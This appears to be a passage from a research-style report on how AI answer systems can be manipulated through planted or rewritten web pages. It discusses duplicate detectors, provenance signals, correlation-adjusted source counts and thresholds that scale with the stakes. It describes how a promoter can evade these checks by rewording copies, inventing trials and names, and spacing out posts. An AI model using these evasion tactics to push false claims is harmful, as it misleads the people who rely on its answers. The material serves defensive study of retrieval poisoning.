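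In *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, Bara (2026) gives an example of why independence is hard to recognize. Three analysts predict that a company will default, each using different evidence: the company's accounts, bank payment data and interviews with suppliers. Three others write different, detailed arguments that all come from the same credit-rating report. Both groups can produce equally varied text, but the first group's agreement deserves more trust. Bara proves that, in general, no method that sees only the reports can tell these situations apart.

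In another test, an AI agent wrote reports from a single source document, and a program combined them as if they were independent. The program's estimated range contained the true value 94% of the time with one report but only 26% with 32, because the range had become far too narrow.

Removing duplicates helps when copies look alike. In 200,000 English news articles, Metales and colleagues found that 18.9% closely matched an article from another outlet. Their detector, which compares overlapping runs of five words, caught 92% of copies edited the way newspapers edit agency stories, but none of the copies that three language models had reworded. Bara found the same weakness in a different duplicate filter. Changing how reports were written changed the number of groups the filter found by an average of 1.4, while quadrupling the number of underlying sources changed it by only 0.04.

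Metales and colleagues had more success comparing facts. They measured how many of the people, places and organizations named in a report were missing from an earlier, similar one, because rewrites seldom add new names. This test separated AI rewrites from independent reports of the same event almost perfectly, but it recognized only 17% of real articles derived from the same source. A promoter could also invent new names for each version to evade the test.

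They then inserted true and false claims into 15,084 real articles and showed a model only one report from each group of detected copies before it judged the claims. This reduced the share of false claims that the model phi4 accepted from 57–67% to 9% for plain copies, 14% for rewrites and 34% for rewrites with invented details. The share of true claims accepted fell by only 2.4 percentage points. This is the best evidence that counting sources properly can help, although the method doesn't address several outlets agreeing on a lie and writing it up separately.

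Shared ownership can reveal some of the dependence that wording misses. Metales and colleagues classified a sample of 150 pairs of matching articles and found that 52 carried the same agency story, 40 came from outlets with the same owner and 22 came from other syndication. Ownership records would therefore have identified about a third of the 123 genuine matches. They would help little with posts from several user accounts, because the AI company doesn't know who owns the accounts, though the platform may. Timing can connect such accounts, as it did in the paid Chinese network, but a patient promoter can space out the posts to avoid this.

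Research on truth discovery, the problem of working out which conflicting sources are right, offers a cleverer test. Xin Luna Dong and colleagues showed that shared mistakes are much stronger evidence of copying than shared correct answers. Suppose two sites are each right 80% of the time and every question has ten equally likely wrong answers. If the sites are independent, they make the same mistake 0.4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 ÷ 10). If one copies the other, they do so 20% of the time. One shared mistake therefore multiplies the odds of copying by 50, while a shared correct answer multiplies them by only 1.25.

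This test requires many facts that both sites cover and a way to identify which answers are mistakes. Two shopping sites with thousands of prices might provide enough facts. The pages about Ulvexa share one false claim, and without an honest source the system has no way to identify it as false.

AI developers have also begun asking models to trace where evidence comes from. In *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026), a model groups an answer's citations by "evidence root", such as one experiment, interview or dataset, and the answer passes the diversity threshold if it has at least two roots. An answer that cites only two reprints of the same press release fails, even if the sites have different owners. But a promoter can make up a trial on one page and an interview with a doctor on another, and a model that only reads the pages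 cannot detect that neither took place.

If a system does know that reports have a common origin, it can give them partial credit. Bara discusses a formula that treats m related reports as

m ÷ (1 + ρ(m − 1))

independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between them. If ρ is 0.5, the 13 purchased posts count as about 1.9 sources, and even a thousand posts would count as fewer than two. They could never pass a threshold of three. If the system failed to notice the connection, however, it would set ρ to zero and count all 13.

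### Wikipedia's version of the rule

Wikipedia's human editors have long applied a similar rule. A subject normally qualifies for its own article only if several reliable sources, independent of the subject, have covered it in some depth. The rule sets no fixed number of sources, and editors usually count several publications by one author or organization as one source. This keeps out many companies and products whose only coverage is their own publicity.

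The rule also keeps out worthy subjects that journalists have overlooked. In May 2018, a reviewer rejected a draft article about the physicist Donna Strickland because its references didn't show that she qualified for one. That October she shared the Nobel Prize in Physics. Strickland had published many papers, but a scientist's own papers don't count as independent coverage of that scientist.

An AI system that applied this rule to every answer would be stricter than Wikipedia, whose editors accept one reliable source for an ordinary statement within an article and ask for several good ones when a claim is exceptional. One reliable page could establish when a village football club was founded, but a claim that a supplement cures autism would need much more.

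### Softer rules

A system can flag a claim as supported by only one source instead of refusing to answer. Shen and colleagues also suggest reporting each side when good sources form several consistent groups.

Some evidence suggests that models can express this sort of doubt. When Metales and colleagues let phi4 answer "unsure" to false claims about invented people, it did so for 68% of claims supported by one report but only 4% of those supported by three copies. Gemini 2.5 Pro was unsure about 89% of claims with one report, 41% with three copies and none with three differently worded reports. A model may therefore express doubt about a claim from one planted page but stop doing so once the promoter publishes two more versions.

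Information about where the reports came from helped Gemini 2.5 Pro much more than phi4. Given a note that three copies were reprints of one agency story, Gemini accepted none of the false claims, and it always chose "unsure" when that was an option. Phi4 accepted 82% despite the note. Even without an instruction, a table listing each report's original source reduced Gemini's acceptance rate from 76% to 1%, while phi4's barely changed. Better models may make good use of accurate information about sources, but the researchers supplied that information, and a real system would first have to find it.

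The required number of sources, like a confidence threshold, could vary with the stakes. Suppose 20 of the 100 questions concern medicine, money or someone's reputation. Eight of them have one source, five have two and seven have three or more, the same proportions as in the other 80. If the system required three sources for these 20 questions and one for the rest, it would refuse 13 questions instead of 65. It would still be easy to steer on the other 80, and it would have to recognize high-stakes questions correctly. For example, a question about an old radio becomes high-stakes if the answer explains how to open its high-voltage power supply.

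### Adding honest sources

Another approach is to publish more about the topic. A public body or AI company could pay reliable writers to answer neglected questions, so that the system could give a good answer instead of refusing. Even one good page may help a lot, since a single fact-check seemed to be enough to make a model reject a false claim in the audit.

Reaching a threshold of three is much harder. The 40 questions with one source would each need two more, and the 25 with two would each need one more, or 105 new reports in all. The reports would also have to be independent. If one organization published them all, they would add only one source per question, which would bring the 25 questions to three but leave the 40 at two.

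The money would go further on questions that many people ask and few pages answer. Demand Media used almost the same calculation to choose topics for cheap articles, and a company with search records could use it to plan good ones. That would help with outdated medical terms but much less with a new name such as Ulvexa, because many parents would already have read the promoter's answer by the time their searches were numerous enough to attract attention.
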